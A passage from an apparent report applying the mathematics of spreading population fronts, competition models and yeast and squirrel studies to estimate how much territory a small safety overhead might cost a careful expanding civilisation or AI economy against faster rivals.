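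Random fluctuations also affect how soon a small speed difference shows. In the simulations, the front's position wandered like a diffusing particle, so its typical random displacement grew with the square root of time. The gap caused by a speed difference grows in proportion to time and eventually exceeds this displacement. This takes a hundred times as long for a 1% difference as for a 10% difference, so a slightly slower competitor has a decent chance of being ahead early on.

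### Small numbers at the edge

The Fisher-KPP equation treats density as continuous, so far ahead of the front it allows a millionth of a bacterium to grow, whereas real populations consist of whole individuals. Brunet and Derrida (1997), in *Shift in the velocity of a front due to a cut-off*, corrected for this by setting growth to zero wherever the density fell below a cut-off, roughly the density of one individual. This slows the whole front, because growth at the leading edge sets the speed of a pulled front.

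If N is the number of individuals in a small region behind the front, and the units are chosen so that the uncorrected speed is 2, the corrected speed is approximately

v ≈ 2 − π²/(ln N)²

The correction shrinks very slowly as N grows, because it depends on the logarithm of N. A front with a thousand individuals in that region is about 10% slower than the simple formula predicts. With a million it is 2.6% slower, and with a billion 1.1%. Brunet and Derrida checked the formula in simulations with cut-offs as small as 10^−17, and in a separate model with a finite number of randomly moving particles. *Validity of the Brunet-Derrida formula for the speed of pulled fronts* (Benguria, 2007) showed that the formula is the leading term for small cut-offs but falls outside the possible range when the cut-off is large enough. The figure for a thousand individuals is therefore less reliable than the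 others.

A front of a million individuals loses about as much speed to this effect as it would to a 5% cut in growth. But a rival with similar numbers loses the same amount, so only a difference in numbers gives either side an advantage. A competitor with a tenth as many individuals at the front is about 1.2% slower, and one with only 5% fewer is around 0.02% slower. Overheads in settled territory might therefore slow a pulled front very slightly, by leaving fewer individuals near the edge, which qualifies the earlier claim that they don't slow it at all.

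*The Weakly Pushed Nature of "Pulled" Fronts with a Cutoff* points out that a pulled front with a cut-off is technically weakly pushed, because nothing grows at the outermost edge and the population just behind it must drive the advance. For most purposes this distinction doesn't matter. The correction for finite numbers is different in fully pushed fronts, where Birzu and colleagues found that it shrinks in proportion to 1/N, so it soon becomes negligible as N grows.

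Because real populations consist of whole individuals, a thin initial scatter stretching far ahead of the front also can't keep its speed above 2√(rD) indefinitely. In the smooth equation it can, and the speed is 25% higher if the population's density falls off half as steeply as at the edge of an ordinary pulled front. A real scatter ends at its last individual, and the extra speed disappears after the front reaches that point.

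### Rare long jumps

Everything so far assumes that individuals move only short distances. Plants and animals sometimes travel much further, on the wind or in a ship's cargo. A single migrant that lands far ahead of the front can start an outpost, which grows, produces its own migrants and eventually merges with the main population.

Hallatschek and Fisher (2014), in *The acceleration of evolutionary spread by long-range dispersal*, worked out when such jumps matter. They modelled a beneficial mutation spreading through an existing population, and noted that the results also apply by analogy to invasive species. They assumed that, on a flat surface, the rate of jumps to a spot at a given distance falls off as 1/distance^(2 + μ). A large μ makes long jumps very rare.

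If μ is above 3, the front still moves at a constant speed. Between 2 and 3, the front accelerates, and the radius of the occupied area grows as a power of time. At μ = 2.5, for example, the radius grows with the square of time. Below 2, the radius grows faster than any power of time, but more slowly than an exponential. As μ approaches zero, distance stops mattering and the population grows exponentially, as a well-mixed population does.

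Between 2 and 3, the front accelerates even though individuals' average movements look like ordinary diffusion over long periods and D is finite. This happens because the front depends on the longest jumps so far. An observer who measured the typical colonist's movements and used them to calculate 2√(rD) would badly underestimate the speed.

The most important finding for safety overheads is that a growth advantage has a "relatively minor role" in this kind of spread. When moves are short, slower growth slows the front permanently. Where the radius grows as a power of time, slower growth of established outposts delays the start of the acceleration but hardly affects the long-run expansion. An overhead on growing an outpost may therefore slow the expansion by less than the 2.5% by which it would slow a pulled front.

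An overhead on founding outposts does slow the spread. In Hallatschek and Fisher's formula, the population's size depends on the rate of successful jumps multiplied by time, so with 5% fewer successes the population takes 5.3% longer to reach any given size. At μ = 2.5, its radius at any moment is almost 10% smaller. A growth overhead can also reduce the number of successful jumps, because in their model a newly arrived mutant with a smaller advantage is more likely to die out by chance.

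These long-run laws can take impractically long to appear. Hallatschek and Fisher calculate that for μ = 1.8 the mutants would have covered the Earth long before their spread settled into its final pattern. Until the spread settles, growth and jump rates both affect the outcome in more complicated ways.

A strong Allee effect removes the acceleration. A lone migrant who lands too far ahead of the front is below the threshold density and, as Korolev explains, can't establish a viable population. Long jumps then speed up the front only if enough migrants travel together.

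### A minimum industrial base

The Allee threshold strongly affects the speed of a front, so it matters whether an AI-run economy or a settlement in space would have one. We can't determine this from the models, but we can use them to work out what to look for. What follows is informed speculation.

The obvious candidate for a size threshold is a minimum industrial base. A settlement run by machines must replace whatever breaks, including computer chips, which take a long chain of specialised equipment and materials to make. If a small settlement can't make every part it needs, it loses machines faster than it replaces them and shrinks unless supplies arrive from elsewhere. Above some size, it can make every part and begins to grow. Crawley and Tanaka's model of collaborating AI agents has the same pattern.

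However, a front isn't necessarily pushed just because settlement requires a large starting package. If one of Hanson's seeds can start growth at a new star, the seed counts as the individual, and seeds that land alone can multiply. The front is therefore pulled, no matter how large and expensive each seed is. An Allee effect occurs only if several seeds at the same place do better per seed than one does alone. Engineers would have a strong incentive to avoid this effect by designing a seed that could start an industry without help.

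Unlike moths, settlers can also plan to arrive in large enough groups. If a settlement needs a thousand machines to survive, its founders can send a thousand together instead of letting them drift in one at a time. Each launch then needs more resources, so there may be fewer launches, but the front doesn't steadily lose settlers who arrive in groups too small to survive. So the extreme magnification in Korolev's model, where a small change slows a nearly stalled front by a fifth, seems unlikely in a planned expansion with plenty of resources. It is more plausible for a first settlement that can barely support itself.

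Some safety measures would raise the threshold. A settlement that had to keep humans alive would need food, air and medical care before it could support itself. A rule that two independent systems must check every major decision would require more hardware in even the smallest outpost. A rival without these rules could survive with less. The effect of such measures on speed would depend more on how much they added to the smallest viable settlement than on their share of a mature settlement's resources. Life support might use a trivial share of the resources of a world with a large industry but be too much for a base with fifty machines.

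Other careful habits would lower it. A competitor whose settlements reliably sent each other spare parts could found outposts that would otherwise fail. So could one that kept backups and avoided reckless risks with its only factory.

On Earth, a threshold of this kind is harder to identify. An AI developer may need a certain amount of computing power to train a competitive model, and a larger developer can spread that cost over more customers. This resembles an Allee effect, because developers that are already big can grow more easily. But the threshold in Korolev's model is a local density, and neighbours can help a sparse area cross it only because they are nearby. A developer's customers and data centres can be anywhere, so its threshold is closer to a minimum total size.

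## How much territory a speed difference takes

A competitor whose front is 1% faster gains ground sideways at 14% of the slower front's speed. If the frontier has a fixed width, the faster competitor soon holds all of it. If the frontier is a growing circle, a single small rival with the same 1% advantage doesn't cut off the slower competitor until the circle is about four billion times wider than it was at the start.

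### The equal-time argument

*Selective sweeps in growing microbial colonies*, which defined the speed advantage s, rests its geometry on two assumptions. Each front advances at a constant speed, and neither competitor can enter ground that the other occupies. Land therefore belongs permanently to whoever reaches it first. (If a stronger rival can take occupied land, the slower side can lose far more.)

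The time a competitor needs to reach a point is the length of its shortest route there through its own territory, divided by its speed. This time must be the same for every point on the frontier at a given moment, hence the name "equal-time argument".

Suppose the front is flat, with the slower competitor advancing at speed v2 on one side of a boundary and the faster one at v1 on the other. The point where they meet has to keep level with the slower front, so in one hour it moves forward by v2. The faster competitor reaches that point by travelling along the boundary, and in the same hour it covers a distance of v1. The boundary is the long side of a right-angled triangle and the forward movement is one of the short sides, so Pythagoras's theorem gives the sideways speed:

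√(v1² − v2²) = v2 × √(s(2 + s))

For small s this is roughly v2√(2s), which is much larger than the difference between the two speeds. A route that slants 8 degrees away from straight ahead is only 1% longer, so a competitor that is 1% faster can take that route and still keep up.

The sideways speed is constant, so the boundary on a flat front is a straight line. If two competitors each hold half of a frontier 100 kilometres wide, with barriers at both ends, the slower one loses its last stretch of frontier after advancing about 350 kilometres when the speed difference is 1%, or about 110 kilometres when it is 10%. Except for the yeast measurements, the worked examples and tables in this section are this report's calculations from the published formulas.

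### Round fronts

On a round front the sideways speed is the same, but the circumference keeps growing. When the radius r increases by a small amount dr, the boundary moves sideways by √(s(2 + s)) × dr. Seen from the centre, this is an angle of √(s(2 + s)) × dr/r. Adding up these angles from the starting radius R0 gives

φ = √(s(2 + s)) × ln(r/R0)

This is the equation of a logarithmic spiral. If the faster competitor starts as one small patch on the edge of the slower one's territory, its two boundaries spiral in opposite directions and meet on the far side, when each has turned through half a circle. The slower competitor then has no frontier left. Setting φ to π gives the radius at which this happens:

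R0 × exp(π/√(s(2 + s)))

| Speed advantage | Sideways speed, as a share of v2 | Growth in radius before one small rival patch encloses the slower side | Growth in radius before enclosure, starting from an equal split | Slower side's share of the frontier after tenfold growth from an equal split |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 20% | 66% | 110-fold | 11-fold | 1% |
| 10% | 46% | 950-fold | 31-fold | 16% |
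| 5% | 32% | 18,000-fold | 135-fold | 27% |
| 1% | 14% | 4 billion-fold | 65,000-fold | 40% |

With a 1% speed difference, a colony that starts with a radius of one centimetre would have to grow to a radius greater than the Earth's circumference before a single rival patch enclosed it.

But the slower side loses most of its share long before enclosure. With a 1% speed difference and an equal split at the start, it holds 40% of the frontier, measured by angle around the centre, after tenfold growth, 29% after a hundredfold and 19% after a thousandfold. It loses about ten percentage points with each further tenfold growth. Its share of all the land is a little higher, because it held more of the frontier in the past. It would keep 42% of the total if the empty land ran out after tenfold growth, and 21% if it ran out after a thousandfold.

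A 5% safety overhead can be much worse than this. In the previous section, a 5% cut in growth alone gave the rival a 2.6% speed advantage. From an equal split, a rival with that advantage encloses the slower side after about 940-fold growth.

The figures also depend heavily on how many places the faster competitor starts from. Every patch spreads sideways from both of its boundaries at the same speed, so ten small patches spaced evenly around the frontier, each 1% faster, would enclose the slower side in ten pockets after ninefold growth, compared with four-billion-fold growth for one patch. One reckless competitor among many careful ones is therefore a much slower threat on a round front than Carlsmith's example might suggest, but a few reckless competitors in different places are a serious threat. If the two sides share the frontier in many narrow strips, it begins to resemble a mixed population.

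### The same advantage in a stirred population

In a well-mixed population, the slower type's share falls exponentially. *Selective sweeps in growing microbial colonies* contrasts this with a flat front, where the share falls steadily, and a round front, where it falls logarithmically.

Suppose a round drop of yeast has a radius of 1.5 millimetres, its front advances at 25 micrometres an hour and its cells double every two hours when food is plentiful. The colony needs 30 doubling times to advance by its own starting radius, and about 30,000, or nearly seven years, for its radius to grow a thousandfold. If two strains began with equal shares of the frontier and one had a 1% advantage, the slower strain would still hold 19% of the frontier after that time. If the two strains were instead stirred together and kept growing for the same time, with the same 1% difference in growth rate, the faster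 strain would outnumber the slower by 2^300, or about 10^90, to one. No real culture has that many cells, so the slower strain would have disappeared long before then.

The gap is so large because most of the yeast on the plate isn't competing. Cells behind the front have stopped growing, and the two strains take territory from each other only where their boundary meets the front.

### Tests with yeast

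Korolev, Müller and colleagues (2012) tested the geometry on baker's yeast, whose cells can't move by themselves. The cells grow mainly at the colony's edge, so the pattern behind the front stays in place and shows which strain held the front earlier. They grew an ordinary strain in competition with a mutant that grows faster because it lacks a mating system that slows growth. *Supplementary information for "Selective sweeps in growing microbial colonies"* reports that they mixed one mutant cell with every 500 ordinary ones and grew the colonies for eight days.

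The patches of mutant yeast had straight sides in colonies that started from a line and spiral sides in colonies that started from a round drop. Where separate colonies collided, the boundary was an arc of a circle. Each shape gives an estimate of s. The researchers compared these estimates with direct measurements of front speed and with results from competition in liquid.

| Method | Estimate of s (± standard deviation) | Repeats |
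| --- | --- | --- |
| Front speeds, line start | 0.10 ± 0.16 | 11 |
| Shape of mutant patches, line start | 0.20 ± 0.13 | 23 |
| Front speeds, round start | 0.16 ± 0.08 | 19 |
| Shape of mutant patches, round start | 0.23 ± 0.04 | 24 |
| Collisions between colonies | 0.17 ± 0.02 | 9 |
| Growth rates in liquid | 0.17 ± 0.03 | 3 |
| Direct competition in liquid | 0.18 ± 0.02 | 3 |

Most of the estimates agree well, but the spiral patches gave a significantly higher value than the collisions or the direct competition in liquid. Yeast colonies thicken to about a millimetre, while the theory treats them as flat, so the researchers suspect that the mutant grew on top of the ordinary strain. One small patch would enclose the slower strain after 176-fold growth if s is 0.17, but after only 80-fold growth if s is 0.23.

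The team also varied the advantage with a drug that slows an ordinary strain but not a resistant one. The estimates from plates agreed well with those from liquid over a wide range of drug concentrations. The spiral also fitted a fast-growing variant that arose by chance in a colony of the bacterium *Pseudomonas aeruginosa*, with s = 0.33.

The fits are less impressive than they look, because the researchers chose how much of each boundary to fit based on how well the curve matched it. For each patch, they used the longest stretch of boundary, measured inwards from the colony's edge, for which the theoretical curve explained more than 99.5% of the variation in position. Using a fixed starting point gave the same estimates of s within the margin of error, so the choice probably didn't bias the estimates much.

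More importantly, the method becomes unreliable at small advantages. Below about 2%, Korolev and colleagues excluded some boundaries because they were too irregular to meet the standard. A slightly faster strain also takes a long time to establish its own clear patch, and chance can eliminate it first. The experiments are good evidence for the geometry at advantages of around 20%, but the results for 1% are extrapolations.

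### Colonies that start apart

Now suppose the competitors start at two separate points, a distance l apart. If each colony travels in a straight line, both reach a point at the same moment when it is 1 + s times as far from the faster colony's start as from the slower one's. These points form a circle around the slower colony's start, and the farthest of them is a distance l/s from that start. *Selective sweeps in growing microbial colonies* therefore gives the time to enclosure as l/(v2 × s). With a 1% speed difference, this is a hundred times as long as the slower colony would take to cross the original gap.

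This result does not hold on the far side of the slower colony. Straight lines from the faster colony's starting point to that side cross the slower colony's territory, which the second assumption rules out. The faster colony has to go around, which takes longer.

Research on crystals had already dealt with this problem. In 1991 Schaudt and Drysdale introduced the crystal-growth Voronoi diagram, which shows the area each crystal ends up covering when several grow from separate seeds at different speeds. Blair-Stahn (2012), in *A Geometric Perspective on First-Passage Competition*, formally defined these diagrams and described the slower crystal's territory as a teardrop, with a circular arc for its head and two logarithmic spirals forming its tail.

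Assouline (2021), in *Growth Competitions on Spherically Symmetric Riemannian Manifolds*, shows where the shape changes. The circle is correct on the half facing the faster colony, up to a right angle from the line between the two starting points. There, the boundary is at a distance of l/√(s(2 + s)) from the slower colony's start. Each spiral then makes a quarter-turn around the back, so the faster colony completes the enclosure at a distance of

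l/√(s(2 + s)) × exp(π/(2√(s(2 + s))))

| Speed advantage | Crossing times before enclosure, full circle | Crossing times before enclosure, with spirals |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 20% | 5 | 16 |
| 10% | 10 | 67 |
| 5% | 20 | 420 |
| 1% | 100 | 457,000 |

The correction is modest when the advantage is large and enormous when it is small. The yeast experiments couldn't have revealed the mistake because they ended after eight days. For colonies starting a millimetre apart, with s at 0.17, the circle formula predicts enclosure after roughly ten days and the corrected formula after more than a month.

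### How far a head start carries

In a race along a line, a competitor with a lead of h travels a further h/s before a rival that is faster by a fraction s catches up. A lead of one kilometre lasts another 100 kilometres against a rival that is 1% faster, and another 10 kilometres against one that is 10% faster.

A head start matters much more on open ground, because the early competitor already occupies land that its rival has to go around. Suppose a careful competitor spreads in all directions for one year before a single faster rival appears at its edge. A rival that is 20% faster encloses it by about year 110, one that is 10% faster by year 950, and one that is 1% faster after four billion years. Every distance in the enclosure formula scales with R0, so doubling the head start doubles these times and quadruples the land the slower competitor ends up with.

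Starting with a larger share of the frontier also helps. A competitor that is 1% slower and has two boundaries with its rival loses 31 percentage points of the frontier over thousandfold growth, so it would need to start with 81% to finish with half.

The position of the land matters too. Blair-Stahn studied a faster competitor that starts at the point of a wedge of empty land while a slower one holds everything outside the wedge. If the wedge is narrow enough, the slower competitor closes in from both sides and traps the faster one. For fronts that move equally fast in all directions, the angle below which this happens depends only on s. A competitor that is 1% faster is trapped in any wedge narrower than 164 degrees, and one that is 20% faster is trapped in any wedge narrower than 113 degrees. In a wider wedge, the faster competitor keeps growing forever.

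The slower side can trap a 1% faster rival without surrounding it completely, but it has to hold both edges of the wedge for as far as the race continues. That takes a much larger head start than a few years of early growth would normally provide.

### Three dimensions and curved space

In *Spatial evolution of tumors with successive driver mutations*, Antal, Krapivsky and Nowak (2013) applied the same reasoning to a model of a ball-shaped tumour that grows only at its surface, where a mutation has produced a faster type of cell. The patch of faster cells spreads over the surface at the same sideways speed as in two dimensions and encloses the original cells after the same growth in radius.

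The shares along the way differ between a disc and a ball, because a circular patch spreading over a sphere gains area slowly at first and fastest around the halfway point. With a 1% speed advantage, one small patch takes 22% of a ball's surface by the time the radius has grown a thousandfold, compared with 31% of a disc's edge. If the two sides start with equal shares, the same growth leaves the slower side with only 8.5% of the surface, compared with 19% of the edge. The third dimension therefore helps the slower side while it holds the majority but hurts it once it is in the minority.

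This comparison is slightly biased against three dimensions, because a thousandfold increase in radius multiplies a disc's area by a million but a ball's volume by a billion. If the disc and the ball each grow a millionfold in total size, the slower side's share of the frontier falls from half to 19% on the disc and 20% on the ball. When the two sides start with equal shares and the speed advantage is small, the amount of growth affects the outcome more than the number of dimensions does.

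Assouline proved that the faster competitor always encloses the slower one in flat space of any dimension. But in the hyperbolic plane, a curved surface on which a circle's circumference grows exponentially with its radius, both competitors can expand forever if they start far enough apart. The faster one still gains ground sideways, but the total angle it gains stays below a fixed limit because the frontier lengthens so quickly.

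Something similar can happen on networks that branch like hyperbolic space. Candellero and Stauffer (2018), in *Coexistence of competing first passage percolation on hyperbolic graphs*, studied a random model in which one type spreads from a single point and activates scattered seeds of a second type when it reaches them. The first type has some chance of surviving forever if the seeds are sparse enough, however fast the second type spreads. So a slower competitor's long-run survival depends on both the speed difference and how quickly new frontier appears.

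### Random growth

Real fronts are irregular, so luck might let a slower competitor keep some frontier forever. Mathematicians study whether this can happen using the two-type Richardson model, which Häggström and Pemantle introduced in the 1990s. Two types spread over a grid. Each occupied site passes its type to an empty neighbour after a random delay, which is shorter on average for the faster type. Once occupied, a site never changes type.

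Häggström and Pemantle conjectured that both types can grow forever only if they are equally fast, and in the same paper proved that two equally fast types have some chance of doing so on a two-dimensional grid. In 2000 they proved that unequal types have no chance for almost every ratio of speeds, in any number of dimensions. The possible exceptions were at most countable, meaning they could be put in a numbered list.

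As Blair-Stahn pointed out, nobody could still name a single ratio at which coexistence was definitely impossible. To complete the proof, someone had to show that coexistence on the grid becomes less likely as the speeds move further apart. Nobody could, and although the claim seems obvious, it is false on some irregular networks.

*The two-type Richardson model in the half-plane* (Ahlberg, Deijfen and Hoffman, 2018) settled the question for a grid with a straight edge when both types start on that edge. *No coexistence in the two-type Richardson model when one side is stronger* (Amir, Elboim and Kozma, 2026) proved the conjecture for the full two-dimensional grid, so if the speeds differ at all, the probability that both types grow for ever is zero.

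The hard case to rule out was the slower type almost surrounding the faster one and leaving it a narrow, winding tunnel. The bends could cancel the faster type's advantage, and if a wider tunnel formed each time it was about to escape, the contest might never end. Amir and colleagues showed that random variation prevents this. If, by time T, the faster type's stretch of frontier has never been much wider than T^(1/4), the slower type will almost certainly close the tunnel eventually. If it has ever been much wider than that, the faster type will almost certainly escape and surround the slower one.

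Their proof uses a result OpenAI published in October 2026, that the large-scale shape of a single type's territory has no flat sides. The result made the argument much simpler, although the three mathematicians had already been writing a version without it. The conjecture is still open in three or more dimensions, where the faster type can have many branches that split and merge instead of one tunnel.

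Either type can surround the other through early luck, so the theorem doesn't guarantee that the faster type wins. A large head start improves the slower type's chances, but a finite head start can't make permanent coexistence possible. Deijfen and Häggström proved in *The initial configuration is irrelevant for the possibility of mutual unbounded growth* (2015) that the starting territories don't affect whether both types can grow for ever, as long as each is finite and neither already surrounds the other.

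## What happens after the front has passed

The models so far assume that land belongs permanently to whoever reaches it first. Speed is worth much less if a stronger rival can take the land later. In the standard model of two competing species, a type that spreads 5% faster than its rival but loses to it in direct contest may hold only about 14% of the range. But in the same model, an ongoing safety overhead of just 1% can let a rival overrun a careful competitor's settled land, at a tenth of the speed at which fronts cross empty land.

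### The competition model

The Lotka-Volterra competition model adds a second population to the Fisher-KPP equation and lets each population hold back the other's growth:

∂u/∂t = ∂²u/∂x² + u(1 − u − av)

∂v/∂t = d ∂²v/∂x² + rv(1 − v − bu)

Here u and v are the densities of the two types, each as a share of the density it would reach alone. The units of time and distance are chosen so that u's growth and dispersal rates equal 1, which means u alone advances at a speed of 2. The letters r and d now stand for v's growth and dispersal rates relative to u's, and v alone advances at 2√(rd). The number a measures how strongly v holds back u, relative to u's own crowding, and b measures how strongly u holds back v, relative to v's own crowding.

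We can see who wins at a given place by considering a few newcomers of type u that arrive where v is at full density. There v = 1 and u is almost zero, so the first bracket is 1 − a. The newcomers multiply if a is below 1 and die out if it is above 1. The same test with b shows whether a few v can multiply where u is at full density.

If a is below 1 and b is above 1, u can grow among v but v can't grow among u, so u takes over from any starting numbers. If both are below 1, the two types coexist. If both are above 1, neither can grow from small numbers where the other is well established, so whichever is well established stays, much as with a strong Allee effect.

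A safety overhead can lead to any of these outcomes, depending on how much the competitors rely on the same resources. Suppose two types are identical except that safety work lowers the careful type's growth rate by a constant 5% of its maximum. If each type crowds the other half as much as it crowds itself, the careful type ends up with 46% of the combined population. Its share falls to 26% if each crowds the other 90% as much, and it disappears at 95%. This and the section's other worked examples are this report's calculations from the published results.

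### Escaping into empty land

Girardin and Lam worked out what happens when u is the stronger type, with a below 1 and b above it. If the weaker type v is also slower, it dies out everywhere. If v is faster, it escapes into empty land at its full speed, and a replacement wave follows, in which u displaces v from the land it has settled. When v is only moderately faster, the speed of the replacement wave is

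√(rd) − √a + (1 − a)/(√(rd) − √a)

For example, suppose v is 5% faster and a = 0.5. The front of v moves at 2.1 and the replacement wave at about 1.80, so v holds only the outermost 14% of the range. This band keeps widening, but v eventually loses every place it reaches. It holds the land it reaches in year 100 for about 17 years, so if the empty land ran out that year, v would be gone by about year 117.

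| Speed advantage of the weaker type | Its front speed | Speed of the replacement wave | Share of the range it holds |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1% | 2.02 | 1.95 | 3% |
| 5% | 2.10 | 1.80 | 14% |
| 10% | 2.20 | 1.67 | 24% |
| 20% | 2.40 | 1.51 | 37% |

These shares are for expansion along a line. If the fronts moved at the same speeds on a disc or in a ball, a weaker type with a 5% speed advantage would hold 26% of the disc's area or 37% of the ball's volume, because its band is on the outside.

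The replacement wave moves faster than u's growth rate in land full of v would predict. There, a few individuals of u grow at only half their normal rate, and a pulled front with that growth rate would move at 2√(1 − a), or 1.41. The extra speed comes from a very thin scatter of u beyond v's front, where u has no competitor. When v's front overtakes this scatter, u is already present ahead of the replacement wave. Girardin and Lam call this nonlocal pulling. It stops when v is fast enough, about 41% faster than u for a = 0.5.

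Nonlocal pulling may not happen in real populations. Girardin and Lam say that ecologists might treat their result as a strong case against diffusion equations, in which a population has no outer edge. In a related model they cite, each population has a definite edge and the replacement wave never speeds up. In a real population, the scatter of u beyond v's front would probably disappear as the fronts drew apart. The replacement wave would then slow to 1.41, and v would hold a third of the range instead of 14%.

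The 14% also depends on b, which measures how strongly u holds back v. *Sharp estimates for the spreading speeds of the Lotka-Volterra competition-diffusion system* (Wu, Xiao and Zhou, 2022) lists conditions under which a replacement wave into fully occupied land moves at exactly 2√(1 − a). If v's 5% advantage comes equally from growth and dispersal, one of these conditions holds for b up to about 2.9. With a larger b, the wave might be faster than 1.80 even without nonlocal pulling, and v would then hold between 5% and 14%.

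The theorem also assumes that the two types start in limited areas, that conditions are the same everywhere, and that the fast type leaves the land usable. Carlsmith's galaxy-burning rival violates the last assumption, so a stronger civilisation arriving later would find little worth taking. But if the fast type merely settles land thinly or defends it badly, a careful competitor that is slower but stronger eventually gets almost everything.

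### How a 1% cost can lose settled land

The careful competitor may instead be the weaker one. Suppose two types use exactly the same resources, so that every individual crowds every other equally, and the careful type has a constant overhead that lowers its growth rate by 1% of the maximum. Its front through empty land is only 0.5% slower. But its population stops growing at 99% of the density its rival could sustain, so the rival can still grow there at 1% of its maximum rate. Because the speed of a pulled front is proportional to the square root of the growth rate, the rival advances through the settled land at √0.01, or 10%, of its speed in empty land. With a 5% overhead, it advances at 22% of that speed.

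This rival would take about a thousand years to overrun land that the careful type settled from one end in a century. That is slow, but nothing in the model stops it. A front's speed depends on the square root of the growth rate, which halved the effect of a small growth penalty in empty land. In occupied land the square root works against the careful type, because the rival's growth rate starts from zero and the square root of a small fraction is much larger than the fraction itself.

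An overhead that applies only in settled territory hardly slows a pulled front, but it matters a great deal after the front has passed, because the density of the settled population keeps rivals from growing. For example, a civilisation that set aside 1% of its resources for nature reserves might reach new land as fast as anyone and still lose it if rivals could use those resources.

Not every overhead weakens a competitor in this way. A type that grows more slowly but eventually reaches the same density leaves its rival no room to grow in its territory. *Lotka-Volterra competition-diffusion system* (Alfaro and Xiao, 2021) covers this case, where a and b both equal exactly 1. When both types start from limited areas, the faster one still excludes the slower one. The slower type's remnant near its starting point fades no faster than one over the square root of time.

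### When the first arrival can hold on

If a and b are both above 1, small groups can't invade occupied land, and the boundary between two established populations moves at a single speed that depends on the strengths and rates of both. Carrère studied a race in which the slower type starts out dominant and the land ahead is empty. According to Peng, Wu and Zhou (2020), *Sharp estimates for the spreading speeds of the Lotka-Volterra diffusion system*, she found that the faster type enters the empty land at its usual speed. Behind the front, either type may push the other back, depending on the parameters, but the boundary between them moves more slowly than the front.

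There is no nonlocal pulling in this case, because the few individuals of the slower type that get ahead die out once the faster type surrounds them. The type that wins at the boundary also needs a large enough start. *Spreading dynamics for the Lotka-Volterra system with general initial supports* (Guo, 2026) shows that in two or more dimensions, if this type starts with a sufficiently large ball of territory, it eventually takes over any fixed region, whatever territory the other type held at the start.

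The previous section assumed that each side keeps what it reached first, which is true if the boundary between them stands still. The outcome also depends on how an overhead works. The next table compares a careful type with an otherwise equal rival when each type holds back the other more than itself.

| How a 5% overhead works | Front speed lost in empty land | Boundary with the rival |
| --- | --- | --- |
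| Growth, losses and dispersal are all 5% slower | 5% | Stands still |
| Dispersal is 5% lower | 2.5% | Moves against the careful type |
| Running cost of 5% of maximum growth | 2.5% | Moves against the careful type |
| Growth and losses are 5% slower | 2.5% | Moves in the careful type's favour |

A competitor that does everything 5% more slowly loses the most speed in empty land, but it can still hold its boundary. This follows from a result, quoted by Peng and colleagues, that only a and b determine which way the boundary moves when a type's growth and dispersal differ from its rival's by the same factor.

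Kenne (2026), in *Complete characterization of the sign of the wave speed*, proved that when two strong competitors differ only in how fast they disperse, the faster disperser always gains ground. Mathematicians had previously shown this only for some combinations of dispersal and competition. The result is surprising because most individuals that wander into hostile territory die. Girardin (2019), in *The effect of random dispersal on competitive exclusion*, describes the lesson as "Unity is not strength," meaning that exploring enemy territory at random works better than staying together, even with heavy losses.

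The last row follows from Kenne's theorem after a change in the unit of time. It is probably an artefact, because slowing the whole growth term also slows deaths, so the careful type's members survive longer in hostile territory. A running cost seems more realistic. For the running-cost row, *Propagation speed of traveling waves for diffusive Lotka-Volterra system with strong competition* (Nakamura and Ogiwara, 2025) cites an earlier proof that raising one side's net growth rate always shifts the boundary's speed in that side's favour.

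Greater strength in direct competition can make up for lower dispersal. Peng and colleagues quote another condition, which guarantees that a careful type with 5% lower dispersal will gain ground if it holds back its rival at least 11% more strongly than the rival holds it back, though a smaller difference might be enough. Nakamura and Ogiwara also show that when the two types differ greatly in competitive strength, no change in dispersal or growth rates can reverse the outcome.

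All these results assume uniform land. Girardin explains that on patchy land a boundary can get stuck, and both types then persist. Patchiness can also favour the slower disperser. If every individual crowds its neighbours equally, whatever their type, the slower disperser wins because fewer of its members move from good ground to bad. The gaps between stars might also stop a boundary, if settled star systems can be defended.

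### Grey squirrels and red squirrels

Grey squirrels have replaced red squirrels across most of England and Wales. ShootingUK's *Grey squirrels* (2026) dates the invasion from the release of a pair of greys in Cheshire 150 years ago and puts the remaining reds at 287,000. *Novel Host-Related Virulence Factors Are Encoded by Squirrelpox Virus* estimates that the UK has about 160,000 reds, three-quarters of them in Scotland.

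*The spatial spread of the grey squirrel in Britain* lists three explanations for why grey squirrels replaced reds: competition, diseases that the greys brought, and environmental changes that would have reduced the reds anyway. The last is plausible. According to *Finite element analysis of feeding in red and gray squirrels*, reds almost died out in Scotland in the 18th century, before the greys arrived, probably because people destroyed woodland and the climate was colder. Reds then recovered, reached their widest range around 1900 and declined steeply from the 1920s.

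*On the spatial spread of the grey squirrel in Britain* used a competition model with diffusion, with parameters estimated from field data. In the model, grey squirrels advanced in waves at speeds typical of the real invasion, and the paper suggests that competition alone could explain the loss of red squirrels over large regions. But it also reports that the results look much like those for a single species spreading without any competitor, so the speed of the greys is weak evidence that competition caused the loss of the reds.

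There is good evidence that disease matters. Greys carry squirrelpox, a virus that rarely makes them ill but usually kills reds. *Disease threats posed by alien species* found that reds declined 17 to 25 times faster in regions where greys carried the virus than where they didn't. The two species overlapped for only three to four years, both in the field and in the study's model. The model predicted that stopping the decline in Cumbria would require killing more than 60% of the greys. Such models may overstate the effect of the virus, since *European red squirrel population dynamics driven by squirrelpox* points out that they have generally assumed every exposed red dies, despite evidence that some survive.

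Greys don't outcompete reds in every habitat. In the model in *Infection dynamics in ecosystems*, reds can keep greys out without help from disease or predators if the habitat supports few enough greys, and the two can coexist in some habitats. Discover Wildlife's *Grey squirrel spread is our fault* reports genetic evidence that people carried greys around the country, so they didn't advance as a single front. It reports that Aberdeen's greys are most closely related to populations from Hampshire.

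Britain's squirrels therefore illustrate how a later arrival can replace an established population, but they are a poor test of the formulas for wave speed. They also show that a competitor can displace a rival much faster than its own growth would suggest if it spreads a hazard that it tolerates better. A safety rule against spreading such hazards would stop a careful competitor from using them against rivals, but it would not protect that competitor from a careless one that spreads them anyway.

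### Speed against staying power

Species that are good at reaching empty ground are often bad at holding it, a pattern ecologists call the colonisation-competition trade-off. Weeds, for example, cover bare soil within weeks, and then slower plants shade them out. The pattern has exceptions, because one species can both spread faster and compete better than another.

In the textbook model of this trade-off, the land consists of many patches, and colonists from any patch can reach any other. The stronger type colonises at rate c1 and takes patches from the weaker type, which colonises at rate c2. Disturbances such as fires clear occupied patches at rate m. The stronger type settles at a share of 1 − m/c1 of the patches, and the weaker type survives only if

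c2 > c1²/m

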